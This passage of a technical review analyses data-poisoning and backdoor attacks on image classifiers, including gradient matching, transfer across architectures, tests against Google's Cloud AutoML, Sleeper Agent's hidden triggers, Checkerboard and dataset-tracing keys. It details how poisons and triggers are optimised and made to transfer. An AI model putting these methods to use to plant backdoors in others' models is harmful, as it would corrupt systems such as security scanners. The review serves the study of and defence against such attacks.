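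How realistic such a budget is depends on where the victim gets the pictures. An attacker who can edit a finished dataset, for example on a server from which others download it, can alter 1,280 pictures as easily as 128. An attacker who can only post pictures online would have to supply half the Labradors that the victim collects. That is hardly possible for a common dog, but it might be for a rare species or a new product with few photographs. If the ImageNet figures carried over to the luggage example, the attacker would need to supply a large share of the pictures of safe bags.

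An overall accuracy figure would also hide damage to the poisoned class. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. If the victim misclassified ten more Labradors than a clean network, its accuracy on that class would fall by 20 points, but its accuracy on all 50,000 validation images would fall by only 0.02. *Witches' Brew* compares clean and poisoned accuracy in detail on CIFAR-10, where nine tenths of the adversarial class stayed clean. An operator who checks accuracy class by class has a better chance of noticing any such damage.

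### When the victim collects only part of the data

A victim who gathers images from the web will probably miss some of the poisoned ones. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who posts 1,000 poisoned images on social media and a victim who collects 300 of them. To test this on ImageNet, they removed a random part of the training set, including both clean and poisoned images, before the victim trained. In a second version, the surrogate also trained on only a random part of the data, and the victim trained on a different random part.

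| | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Victim has part of the data | 100% | 60% |
| Surrogate and victim each have part of the data | 80% | 60% |

Each figure is the average of five runs, so the table records five, four, three and three successes. The difference between five successes and three could easily be chance, but the results still show that the attack can work without all the poisons. This fits the method, because the attacker matches the average gradient of all the poisons, and the average over a random half should point in a similar direction. The second row also supports the claim that the attacker does not need to know the victim's full training set.

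However, the test is easier for the attacker than the social media example. Removing 70% of all the images leaves the share of poisons unchanged, while a victim who misses 70% of the poisons but finds clean pictures elsewhere ends up with a smaller share. With a budget of 0.1%, 384 of 1,280 poisons would remain, or 0.03% of a full-sized training set, and clean Labradors would replace the rest. The removal also leaves the victim with only about 390 otters, so its network probably learns to recognise the target less well than one trained on all the data. Tests that remove only poisons would be closer to what happens when someone scrapes the web.

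### Tests by other researchers and on vision transformers

Apart from attacks with hidden triggers, the closest test by another group appears to be in *Data Taggants*. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) adapted gradient matching so that a dataset's owner could detect which models have trained on it. They used the full ImageNet with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16, and trained four victims from new random weights for each experiment. Their networks included ResNets and DeiT, a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others, whereas the networks in *Witches' Brew* slide small filters across the picture.

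The targets were images of random noise, each with a randomly chosen label. Bouaziz and colleagues kept ten such targets, so each had at most about 128 poisons, a tenth of a class. When the victim's training was similar to the surrogate's, they could identify with high confidence models trained on the altered data, by checking whether the chosen labels were among the models' ten highest-scoring classes. They trained most networks for 100 epochs, and the method still worked in a check with 800.

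This is good evidence that matched gradients affect networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, including transformers, even without altering a whole class. It does not replicate the 80% result, because the task is easier. A noise image has no true class, so no clean pictures teach the network the correct answer. Ranking in the top ten of 1,000 classes is also much easier than ranking first, and the owner can combine weak signals from several targets, whereas the luggage attacker must cause one particular mistake.

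In the undergraduate thesis *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peery (2023) tried to make a small DeiT misclassify ordinary photographs. The victims started from pretrained weights, which should make them easier to attack than networks trained from scratch. The attack failed on the first dataset, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images. The attacker altered 50 pictures (0.1%) with a generous bound of 32, and the victim used the heavy augmentation recommended for DeiT, including Mixup and Cutmix, which pastes part of one picture into another.

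The attack had worked in a preliminary test in which the victim continued training from the surrogate's own weights, so the poisons could affect this architecture when they didn't have to transfer to different weights. Peery then switched to CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and only light augmentation, and all eight victims classified a dog as a frog.

Peery takes the failure as a sign that vision transformers are naturally more robust. But the two tests differ in dataset, budget, image size and augmentation, and the failed one seems to have used only one target and one victim. The successful attack also had an easy victim, since the clean network was only 73% accurate, compared with 92% for the ResNet-18 in *Witches' Brew*. Augmentation could explain at least part of the contrast, and Peery recommends Mixup and Cutmix as a defence. The SAPA experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that Mixup alone does not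 stop gradient matching on every network.

The attack may also need more computing resources against transformers. Differentiating the gradients a second time takes a lot of memory, and Peery's program often ran out unless the changes were confined to a few patches of each picture. Geiping and colleagues measured their four GPU-hours on smaller and older architectures, so how much GPU time it would take to poison a large transformer remains unclear.

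## Unknown architectures and Google's Cloud AutoML

In most of the experiments so far, the victim and the surrogate had the same architecture. In practice, the attacker would often have to guess the victim's architecture. The luggage operator has no reason to publish its network's design, and may not know it if it uses a commercial training service. In this black-box setting, the attacker still computes the poisons on a surrogate, but the victim may train a different kind of network on them.

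### What has to carry over

A new architecture is a bigger change than a new seed. Two ResNet-18 networks with different seeds have the same layers, so each entry in one network's gradient has a counterpart in the other's. But a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, whereas MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, has fewer than four million, so the cosine between their gradients is undefined. The attack works only if a training step on the poisons also lowers the adversarial loss in the victim's network, although the attacker optimised the alignment for a different set of weights.

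The formula for the last layer multiplies the inner product of two error vectors by the inner product of two feature vectors. It suggests that the error part of the alignment is more likely to carry over to an unknown architecture, because the error vectors depend only on the labels and the predicted probabilities, which are similar in any two networks that classify about equally well. The features depend on what each network has learned to detect, so a perturbation that changes them in one network may hardly affect them in another.

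For example, if an attacker raises one pixel by 8 and lowers its neighbour by 8, the output of a filter that averages the two pixels stays the same, while the output of a filter that subtracts one from the other changes by 16. Real networks learn many filters of both kinds, so a perturbation usually affects some architectures more than others.

Geiping and colleagues cite research on evasion attacks that concerns gradients with respect to the pixels, which have the same number of entries for every architecture. Gradient matching uses gradients with respect to the weights, so the analogy is weaker, and experiments are needed to determine whether poisons transfer between architectures.

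### A common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier attacks worked well mainly under the conditions their inventors had chosen. Poison Frogs, for example, succeeded in 92% of trials in a setting close to its original one, but in only 4% when the victim was a ResNet-18. In a fine-tuning test on CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% when the victim used the attacker's own feature extractor to 8.5% when the victim used one of two other architectures.

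In the benchmark's training-from-scratch setting, the attacker has a trained ResNet-18 and may alter 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation bound of 8. The victim models are a ResNet-18, a MobileNet-V2 and a VGG11, an older design without shortcuts between layers. They train for 200 epochs with random crops and mirroring. The benchmark tests every attack on the same 100 combinations of target, adversarial class and images to alter, selected by a fixed random procedure.

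The 500 poisons are a tenth of their class. To judge whether that share is realistic, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). An attacker who controlled a leading source for a class could therefore poison about a tenth of its images, but probably not much more.

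The table gives poison success for each type of victim. Geiping and colleagues ran the three versions of gradient matching, and the other results come from Schwarzschild and colleagues.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.7% |
| Gradient matching, four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.0% |
| Gradient matching, two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.7% |
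| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Poison Frogs | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Convex Polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |

The two backdoor attacks also add a small patch to the target when the trained network classifies it. Both papers report an average of 2.67% for the hidden-trigger attack, but the mean of its results (0%, 4% and 1%) is 1.67%.

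None of the older attacks succeeded in more than 4% of trials on any architecture. Clean networks with about 95% accuracy would misclassify a random target as one particular wrong class roughly 0.6% of the time, so some of these successes are probably ordinary mistakes. Gradient matching did much better even on VGG11, where it succeeded in eight of 100 trials, too many to be chance. The poisons therefore had a weak effect on an architecture that the attacker had not used.

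It is less clear how much the attack weakens on MobileNet-V2. The drop from 45% to 36% is only 1.3 times its standard error. But Schwarzschild and colleagues ran gradient matching themselves and measured 25% on MobileNet-V2, a drop of 20 points, which is about three times its standard error. Their results for ResNet-18 and VGG11, 45% and 8%, are identical to those of Geiping and colleagues, so those two results may not be independent measurements.

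The benchmark also includes TinyImageNet, with a VGG16 victim and 250 poisons, half of the images in one class. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) and gradient matching in 8 of 25 (32%), a gap that chance could easily produce. Bullseye Polytope also did much better here than on CIFAR-10. Chance doesn't explain that improvement, but the larger share of poisoned images in the class may have helped.

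### Surrogates of several architectures

An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture can compute the poisons on several architectures at once. Gradients from different architectures cannot be added together, so the attacker calculates 𝓑 separately for each surrogate model and minimises the average. Geiping and colleagues used two ResNet-18s, two MobileNet-V2s and two VGG11s as surrogates.

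This raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%, an increase of about five times the standard error of the difference. Four ResNet-18s had achieved only 7%, so the gain came from the mix of architectures and not from the number of surrogates. Success on the other two architectures was about the same as with a single ResNet-18, although the same 500 poisons now had to work on three kinds of network. The main drawback is the extra computation, since the attacker has to train six surrogates and run all of them at every optimisation step.

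Geiping and colleagues conclude that the poisons generalise across architectures, but every victim in this test had an architecture that was also in the ensemble. The experiment shows that an attacker with a short list of likely architectures can prepare for all of them. Whether the poisons also work on an architecture missing from the list could be tested by computing them on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 surrogates alone and using them against VGG11.

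Mixed surrogates also helped feature collision work on victims that didn't use the attacker's feature extractor. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested Poison Frogs, a feature-collision attack, in their fine-tuning benchmark with 100 poisons among 2,500 images. Computing the poisons on several architectures raised success on these victims from 5% to 33%, but lowered it from 59% to 40% when the victim used the attacker's own extractor.

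### Different results for MetaPoison

Huang and colleagues tested transfer differently and found that a VGG network was not a difficult victim at all. In *MetaPoison*, they altered dog pictures so that CIFAR-10 networks would classify ten chosen birds as dogs, with a budget of 1%. They used three architectures both as surrogates and as victims:

| Surrogate | Six-layer victim | ResNet20 victim | VGG13 victim |
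|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

Poisons computed on ResNet20 worked better on VGG13 than on ResNet20 itself, and much better than those computed on VGG13. The researchers suggest that VGG13 was a poor surrogate but an easy victim because it lacks batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training and may keep poisons from fitting one surrogate too closely. They recommend that attackers use the surrogate that produces the strongest poisons, even if the victim has a different architecture.

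These results do not carry over directly to gradient matching. MetaPoison used 24 surrogates at different stages of training and allowed a slight colour change in addition to the bound of 8. The victims did not augment their images, and all targets were birds with the same adversarial class. Any of these differences could explain why poisons from a ResNet did well on VGG13 here but poorly on VGG11 in the benchmark.

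A black-box attacker also doesn't know the victim's training settings. Huang and colleagues varied these for the six-layer network, training 30 victims for each of the ten birds. The attack succeeded in 95% of training runs that used the same settings as the poison computation, 83% to 98% of runs with learning rates between 0.01 and 0.2, and 83% to 96% of runs with mini-batches of 16 to 256 images. Data augmentation during victim training lowered success to 76%, the largest drop in this test. An attacker may therefore not need to guess the learning rate or batch size accurately.

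### Transfer on ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues also computed ImageNet poisons on one architecture and tested them on others, with a budget of 0.1%, a bound of 16 and ten runs per result. The surrogate was always a single network, chosen without knowledge of the victim. They report that these poisons can transfer and cause the intended mistake. Ten runs are enough to show that transfer occurs, but too few to rank pairs of architectures. The budget was also large enough to poison nearly the whole adversarial class.

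### The Cloud AutoML test

In these transfer tests, the researchers had chosen and trained the victim networks themselves. For a more realistic test, Geiping and colleagues tried the attack on Cloud AutoML, a commercial Google service. The customer uploads labelled pictures and sets a limit on computing time, and the service trains a classifier without revealing its architecture or training settings.

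They used the first of their ten ImageNet pairs, where the goal was to make the network classify an otter as a Labrador retriever. They made the poisons using a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on the full dataset, with a budget of 0.1% and a perturbation bound of 32. The service accepted at most a million images, so they uploaded up to 950 training images per class, slightly fewer than 950,000 in total, to leave room for the 50,000 validation images. They had the service train five models on this dataset, each for ten node-hours (a node-hour is one hour of work by one of the service's computing units).

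All five models reached 69% accuracy on the clean validation images. Each ranked Labrador among its top five classes for the otter, but only one ranked it first. By the definition of success used in the other experiments, the attack succeeded in one of five training runs, a rate of 20% with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%.

Reaching the top five would not help the luggage attacker, because the scanner acts only on the top-ranked class. It can still suggest that the poisons had an effect, since a class picked at random from 1,000 has only a 0.5% chance of being in the top five. But Labradors and otters are both furry animals, so a clean network might rank "Labrador retriever" fairly high for some otters. Geiping and colleagues write that the attack moved the class into the top five, but they do not report where AutoML models trained on unaltered data ranked it. Training a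 few such models would have shown whether the poisons raised the ranking.

Repeating the training five times shows how much the result varies between runs, but not between targets. On CIFAR-10, some targets were vulnerable with every seed and others with hardly any. The researchers took the first pair on their list rather than searching for an easy target. But the attack had already worked on this pair with a ResNet-18 victim, so it wasn't one of the hardest.

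The attack was also allowed larger perturbations than the luggage scenario permits. Its bound of 32 was twice the highest in the other ImageNet tests. Geiping and colleagues write that the black-box attack needed the larger perturbations. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 poisons made by another attack with a bound of 25.5 as extremely noisy, and question whether such images still count as clean-label. Noise may be less obvious in the larger ImageNet pictures, but an inspector would be more likely to notice it at a bound of 32 than at 8 or 16.

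Poisons also made up an unusually high share of the Labrador class. As in the other ImageNet tests with a budget of 0.1%, nearly every Labrador in the upload was probably a poison. In the image search, by comparison, the largest source supplied 14 of 100 dogs.

The test therefore shows that gradient matching could cause a chosen mistake in a commercial system whose design the attacker did not know, at least once and under favourable conditions. It gives no useful estimate of how often the attack would work on other targets or with less visible changes.

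### The earlier test on the same service

*MetaPoison* had already attacked Cloud AutoML with CIFAR-10. It used ResNet20 surrogates to alter dog pictures, which were uploaded to the service to train 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. At a poison budget of 0.5%, *MetaPoison* reports a success rate above 15%, or at least four of the 20 models. Validation accuracy hardly changed.

| | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
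|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | Most of ImageNet |
| Targets | 10 birds | 1 otter |
| Models trained by the service | 20 | 5 |
| Time per model | 1 node-hour | 10 node-hours |
| Perturbation bound | 8, plus a slight colour change | 32 |
| Budget | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Share of the adversarial class | 5% | Probably nearly all |
| Poison success | More than 15% | 20% |

The two tests differ in almost everything but their success rates, so the similar rates do not show that the attacks are equally strong. The earlier test is better evidence that a commercial service is vulnerable, since it covered ten targets and used smaller perturbations on a much smaller share of the class. The later test used a far larger dataset, which MetaPoison could have poisoned only with a great deal of computation. Both success rates are well below what the attacks achieved in the laboratory. For instance, ResNet20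 poisons had succeeded on 72% of ResNet20 victims, though at a budget of 1%.

These victims also may not have been trained from scratch. Google describes Cloud AutoML as using transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on other data, and neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a suitable architecture. The description does not specify whether the models in these two tests started from pretrained weights. If they did, they may have been easier to poison than networks trained from random weights. The benchmark is therefore clearer evidence that gradient matching can work on networks trained from scratch with a different architecture.

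### The service today

Nobody can repeat either test on the original service, which Google Cloud deprecated in January 2023 and shut down on 31 July 2024. Google Cloud directed customers to Vertex AI, a newer platform with the same functions. In May 2026, it was making Vertex AI part of a product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

Customers can still train image classifiers there without writing code. Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models* lists image classification and object detection among the tasks AutoML supports, and Google Cloud's *Tutorials overview* includes a guide to training and deploying an image classifier. However, Google has ended the AutoML services for text and video.

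The models behind the current service may differ from those of 2020 in architecture, pretrained weights and augmentation, so the old success rates may no longer apply. A new test would be more informative if it used ten or more targets, several training runs per target, a perturbation bound of at most 16, and some models trained on clean data for comparison.

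## Hidden triggers in Sleeper Agent

In the experiments so far, the attacker chose the target images before the victim trained, so the luggage attacker would have to know in advance exactly how the bag will look in the scanner's picture. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021, published at NeurIPS 2022) adapted gradient matching to a broader goal, which is to make the trained network classify ordinary pictures correctly but give the adversarial class to a picture from a chosen class (the source class) when the attacker adds a small coloured patch (the trigger). The luggage attacker could then get any dangerous bag classified as safe by putting the right sticker on it.

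Researchers call such a weakness a backdoor. Most backdoor attacks paste the trigger into training images, often with wrong labels, and an inspector may notice the trigger or the wrong labels. The hidden-trigger attack in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the trigger out of the training data through feature collision, but it succeeded in at most 4% of trials on networks trained from scratch. Sleeper Agent also keeps the trigger out of the training data, and it uses the same kind of poisons as the original gradient-matching attack.

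The attacker now has to alter the image at test time, which the original threat model ruled out. In return, one set of poisons works for many images, including those created after the attacker computed the poisons. The experiments add the patch digitally, so they do not test whether a printed sticker would work under varying light and angles.

### An average over patched images

The attacker takes K source-class images from the training set, pastes the trigger into each, and averages their adversarial gradients:

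$$a = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde x_k,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

Here x̃ₖ is the source image xₖ with the trigger added. The attacker then optimises the poisons using the usual cosine objective, 250 steps of signed Adam, and differentiable augmentation. The attacker uses the patched images only to compute a, and the victim never trains on them.

This resembles the attack on several targets at once, which worked poorly because the gradients of unrelated targets pull in different directions. Patched images have more in common. Suppose k gradients have equal length, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of ρ. The cosine between their sum and any one of them is

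$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

With ρ = 0, this is 0.25 for sixteen gradients and keeps falling as k grows. With ρ = 0.25, a value chosen only for illustration, it is 0.54 for sixteen gradients and never falls below 0.5. If a new image's gradient also has a cosine of 0.25 with each of the others, its cosine with the sum of sixteen gradients is 0.46, and this approaches 0.5 as k grows. With enough images, the average therefore represents new images nearly as well as the ones used to compute it.

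The trigger is a likely reason for this similarity. The targets in the earlier test also came from one class, but they did not share a patch. When the attacker averages over many patched images, the features of individual pictures partly cancel out, while the effects of the class and the patch remain. The clean data may also counteract the attack less. Thousands of clean images teach the network the true class of a single ordinary target, but none of them shows the patch.

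### Choosing images with long gradients

Souri and colleagues first altered randomly chosen images of the adversarial class, then switched to those whose gradients had the largest norm on the clean surrogate. They argue that an attacker who posts pictures online can choose which ones to alter, and that images with larger gradients may have more effect on training.

Selecting images with large gradients compensates for the cosine objective, which ignores gradient length. In the last layer of a ten-class network, an image whose correct label is given 50% probability has a gradient about fifty times as long as one whose correct label is given 99%, if their features have equal length and the remaining probability is spread evenly. The selection therefore favours images for which the surrogate gives the correct label a low probability.

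### Retraining the surrogate

The original attack uses a surrogate trained only on clean data, but the victim trains on the poisons and may learn to classify them in a way that removes their effect, as happened with Poison Frogs. Souri and colleagues warn that poisons can overfit to a clean surrogate.

Sleeper Agent pauses the optimisation after 50, 100, 150 and 200 steps, and each time trains the surrogate for 40 epochs on the poisoned dataset. The attacker then computes both gradients at the new weights and continues from the current poisons, so the poisons have to work on networks that have already learned from earlier versions of them.

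The table shows each version's success rate on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16. The success rate is the share of patched source-class test images that a newly trained victim assigns to the adversarial class, averaged over runs.

| Version of the attack | Success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger always in the bottom-right corner | 19.25% | 3.01 |
| Trigger at random positions | 33.95% | 4.57 |
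| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% | 5.78 |
| Random positions and selection | 63.49% | 6.13 |
| Random positions, retraining and selection | 85.27% | 5.90 |

Retraining and selection each raise attack success by more than 20 percentage points, whether or not the other is used. These gains are between 2.6 and 3.9 times their standard errors if the results are independent. Attack success was 70.66% with two retrainings, 85.27% with four and 86.48% with eight, so there was little reason to go beyond four.

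Using several surrogates helped less than retraining one. Four ResNet-18s with selection but no retraining reached 74.81%. With retraining, they reached 88.45%, hardly better than a single retrained surrogate. Retraining also takes longer, since four retrainings increase the surrogate's training from 40 epochs to 200.

Souri and colleagues also tracked the alignment between the poisons' gradient and the adversarial gradient while victims trained. The alignment was much higher for poisons made with both additions than for poisons made with neither. This supports the reasons for the additions, but the measurement leaves out the clean images, unlike the one in *Witches' Brew*.

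### Results on CIFAR-10

The trigger was an 8 × 8 pixel patch covering 6.25% of the image. When the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, the full attack succeeded on 85.27% of patched images for ResNet-18, 72.92% for MobileNet-V2 and 75.15% for VGG11. ResNet-18s trained on clean data almost never assigned patched images to the adversarial class.

The poisoned ResNet-18 networks averaged 92.16% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 92.31% for clean networks. On source-class images without the trigger, they averaged 91.50%, compared with 92.36% for clean networks, a difference of about nine images in 1,000. An operator would probably overlook that difference even when checking every class separately.

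Success was above 95% in most runs, so a minority of much weaker runs pulled the average down. Souri and colleagues drew the class pairs at random and attribute much of the variation to the choice of pair, because in some classes a large object dominates the image even when the trigger is present. In a separate comparison with other class pairs, the same attack reached 78.84% on ResNet-18 and 86.60% on VGG11, reversing their earlier order. A difference between architectures in a single test is therefore weak evidence that the attack works better on one of them.

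Success depends strongly on the number of poisons:

| Poisons | Budget | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.71% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.76% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.48% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 81.44% |
| 500 | 1% | 85.27% |

With 50 poisons, the victims still classified 61.04% of patched images correctly, so they assigned about 14% to a wrong class other than the target. Without the patch, they misclassified only 7% of source images. The patch probably causes some of the extra errors by covering part of the object.

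Smaller perturbations also weaken the attack. At a budget of 1%, success was 78.03% when the attacker could change pixel values by up to 14, 63.31% with a bound of 12, 55.75% with 10 and 37.32% with 8. The particular trigger matters less. Over 24 runs, each with a different random patch, success averaged 82.05%. A smaller patch of 6 × 6 pixels reduced success to 64.78%, even with a bound of 20.

The poisons do not have to come from the adversarial class. When Souri and colleagues selected the images with the longest gradients from all ten classes, the attack succeeded 41.90% of the time at a budget of 1% and 66.51% at 3%. These rates are lower than with poisons from the adversarial class alone, which fits the last-layer formula, in which images of that class start with gradients in roughly the right direction. An attacker with enough images could still use several classes to avoid concentrating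 the poisons in one, where an inspector might notice them.

### Unknown architectures

Souri and colleagues also ran the test missing from the benchmark, computing poisons on several architectures and using them against one that they had left out:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, retrained four times | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-34, two of each | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
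| Four networks of the two other architectures | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six networks, victim's architecture included | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

The VGG11 result of 55.28% comes from poisons made only on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. Poisons made by gradient matching can therefore work on an architecture that the attacker has not prepared for, at least when the goal is a trigger. Including VGG11 among the surrogates raised success by 30 points. The difference was only five points for ResNet-18. ResNet-34, a deeper version of the same design, worked slightly better as a surrogate than ResNet-18. The attacks using groups of four and six networks did not use retraining, which might have raised their success further.

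A single VGG11 surrogate reached 57.47% on ResNet-18 victims, compared with 31.96% for a ResNet-18 surrogate on VGG11 victims. But in the MetaPoison tests, poisons transferred much better from a ResNet to a VGG network than from a VGG network to a ResNet, so neither family is the better surrogate for every attack.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues used a bound of 16, a trigger of 30 × 30 pixels (1.8% of the picture) and two retrainings. The attack succeeded 44% of the time on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNet-V2, compared with a chance level of 0.1%. Without retraining, it succeeded 22% of the time on ResNet-18. They give the budget as 0.05%, or 500 images, although 500 is closer to 0.04% of ImageNet. With either figure, the poisons make up between 38% and half of the adversarial class.

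The attack's success rate was still 27.33% with 250 poisons and 28% with a perturbation bound of 8. A larger trigger of 45 × 45 pixels raised the success rate to 50.5%, and a smaller one of 25 × 25 pixels lowered it to 38%.

The poisoned networks were less accurate than the clean ones, at 67.84% compared with 69.76% for ResNet-18 and 68.60% compared with 71.88% for MobileNet-V2. An operator might notice a drop this large. However, the poisons may not have caused it, because the clean figures are probably those of the downloaded torchvision networks, which were trained differently.

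Retraining removes much of the speed advantage that gradient matching had on ImageNet. Each retraining takes 80 epochs. The estimates in *Witches' Brew* imply 81 minutes per epoch, so two retrainings would take nine GPU-days, whereas the original attack took less than four GPU-hours. Nine GPU-days is still far below the 500 GPU-days estimated for MetaPoison.

### Comparisons with other trigger attacks

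Souri and colleagues compared Sleeper Agent with two older attacks on CIFAR-10, using the same class pairs, a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. The older attacks succeeded on 2.8% to 5.0% of patched images, while Sleeper Agent succeeded on 76% to 87%.

Sleeper Agent has done much worse in recent comparisons. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, tested it on six small datasets and measured an average success rate of 4.21%. Their version of CIFAR-10 had only 100 images per class, of which the attacker altered 20. The attack succeeded 10.41% of the time on that dataset, about as often as random guessing among ten classes would. Most of the other existing attacks also rarely succeeded, though two averaged over 20%. These results suggest that Sleeper Agent needs more data, but they do not contradict the results on the full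 CIFAR-10.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, question whether an attacker needs to optimise poisons. Their trigger is a faint chessboard over the whole picture, with single pixels made alternately brighter and darker. If pixel values may change by at most 10, two neighbouring pixels with the value 120 become 130 and 110. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images of the adversarial class, leaves their labels unchanged, and later adds it to any picture they want the network to misclassify.

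The pattern follows from the idea that a trigger should differ as much as possible from the normal variation between images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so Yang and colleagues look for the pattern g that maximises

$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2 \quad\text{with } -1\le g_i\le 1$$

where the first sum runs over all horizontal and vertical neighbours, and λ and β are positive constants. Each squared difference is at most 4, which requires one pixel to be at +1 and its neighbour at −1. A chessboard achieves this for every pair at once, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants. This does not prove that a network will learn the pattern, but with 20 poisons on CIFAR-10 the chessboard succeeded on 95.72% of images, vertical stripes on 84.01% and random noise on 0.64%.

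Yang and colleagues compared the attack with Sleeper Agent on several datasets:

| Dataset | Poisons | Share of the adversarial class | Checkerboard | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.72% | 0.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 96.39% | 1.00% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.04% | 100% | 36.10% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | 520 | 40% | 83.76% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 10% | 100% | 61.3% |

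Making the Checkerboard poisons took less than 0.1 seconds, while most attacks that train a surrogate, including Sleeper Agent, took about 1,000 to 100,000 seconds.

The low result with 20 poisons on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising, since Sleeper Agent reached only 24.71% with 50 poisons and a larger bound. The 61.3% with 500 poisons is below the original 85.27%, but Yang and colleagues used a single source class, and success varies widely between class pairs. The ImageNet result is harder to explain, because Souri and colleagues reached 44% with the same bound and about as many poisons in the adversarial class. A difficult class pair or a difference in implementation could be the reason.

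Yang and colleagues point out that Sleeper Agent has to work on only one source class, whereas Checkerboard has to work on every class except the target, which makes Checkerboard's higher success rate more impressive. But Checkerboard puts its trigger into the training images, so a defender who knows the pattern can look for it. When Yang and colleagues estimated the chessboard component of each CIFAR-10 test image and subtracted it, success fell from 95.72% to 50.04%, though doubling the strength of the trigger brought it back to 89.19%. Sleeper Agent's poisons contain no copy of the trigger, and the attacker can use almost any patch as the trigger. For an attacker who does not need this secrecy, Checkerboard needs less computation and far fewer poisons.

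## Tracing the use of a dataset with Data Taggants and Winter Soldier

A dataset's owner can use gradient matching to detect whether someone has trained a model on the data. Before publishing the dataset, the owner chooses a secret input and a secret answer, then poisons the data so that any model trained on it learns to give that answer to that input. If a model later does so, its developer has probably used the dataset. The owner acts as the attacker and the developer is the victim, but the owner doesn't want to damage the model.

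With gradient matching, the secret pair itself stays out of the dataset. If the owner added it directly, a developer might find it or stop the model from repeating its training examples.

### Random keys for image classifiers

Bouaziz and colleagues developed this idea for images in *Data Taggants*, the ImageNet study described earlier. Each of its noise images forms a secret pair, called a key, with a random label from the 1,000 classes.

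Noise has no correct label, so teaching the model an answer for it should not cause errors on real photographs. To test whether noise also works better as a key, Bouaziz and colleagues tried ordinary test photographs with random labels instead, using the vision transformer DeiT-small and a budget of 0.1%. After 100 epochs, the model ranked the assigned label among its top ten classes for 87.5% of the noise images and 27.5% of the photographs. After 800 epochs, the figures were 85% and 0%. Longer training can therefore remove the effect of gradient matching when the keys are real photographs, at least with about 128 poisons per key and heavy augmentation.

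When there were several targets, Geiping and colleagues had matched the sum of their gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues instead matched each key separately, using its own group of images from the class of its secret label. They also averaged the gradient over several random augmentations at each step and penalized changes that a person would notice.

### The statistical test

The owner shows each noise image to the suspected model and checks whether the secret label is among its k highest-ranked classes. With c classes, a model that has not trained on the data matches a key with probability q = k/c, because the owner drew the label at random. This holds however the model treats noise. Even if it gives the same ten top classes for every noise image, a random label has a 1% chance of being one of them. The labels are independent, so the probability of at least m matches among n keys follows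 the binomial distribution:

$$P(T \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,q^{\,j}\,(1-q)^{\,n-j}$$

This is the p-value, the probability that a model not trained on the dataset would match at least as many keys by chance. With ten keys and q = 0.01, it is 9.6% for one match, 0.4% for two and about 10⁻¹⁷ for nine. Bouaziz and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 0.4% for a threshold of 10% of the keys, but one match reaches that threshold, and the 0.4% applies to two or more.

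The formula also assumes that the labels of the tested keys are random. Bouaziz and colleagues generated 20 keys and kept the ten that were easiest to match on the surrogate, which may favour labels that clean networks already tend to give to noise. This weakens the test only slightly, because a model that wasn't trained on the dataset can't match more of the ten chosen keys than of the original 20. The chance of at least two matches is therefore at most 1.7%, and the chance of at least nine is less than one in a trillion.

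The owner must also prove that they chose the keys before seeing the developer's model, for instance by depositing the keys with a third party, for the p-value to convince anyone else.

### Results on ImageNet

The 87.5% is an average over four DeiT-small victim models. Judging by the standard deviation, three of them matched nine keys and one matched eight. Bouaziz and colleagues combined the four tests into a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁹·⁶. An owner with one suspected model would get a p-value between 10⁻¹⁷ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is convincing enough. Combining the tests this way assumes they are independent, but all four used the same keys, and clean networks may respond to noise in similar ways.

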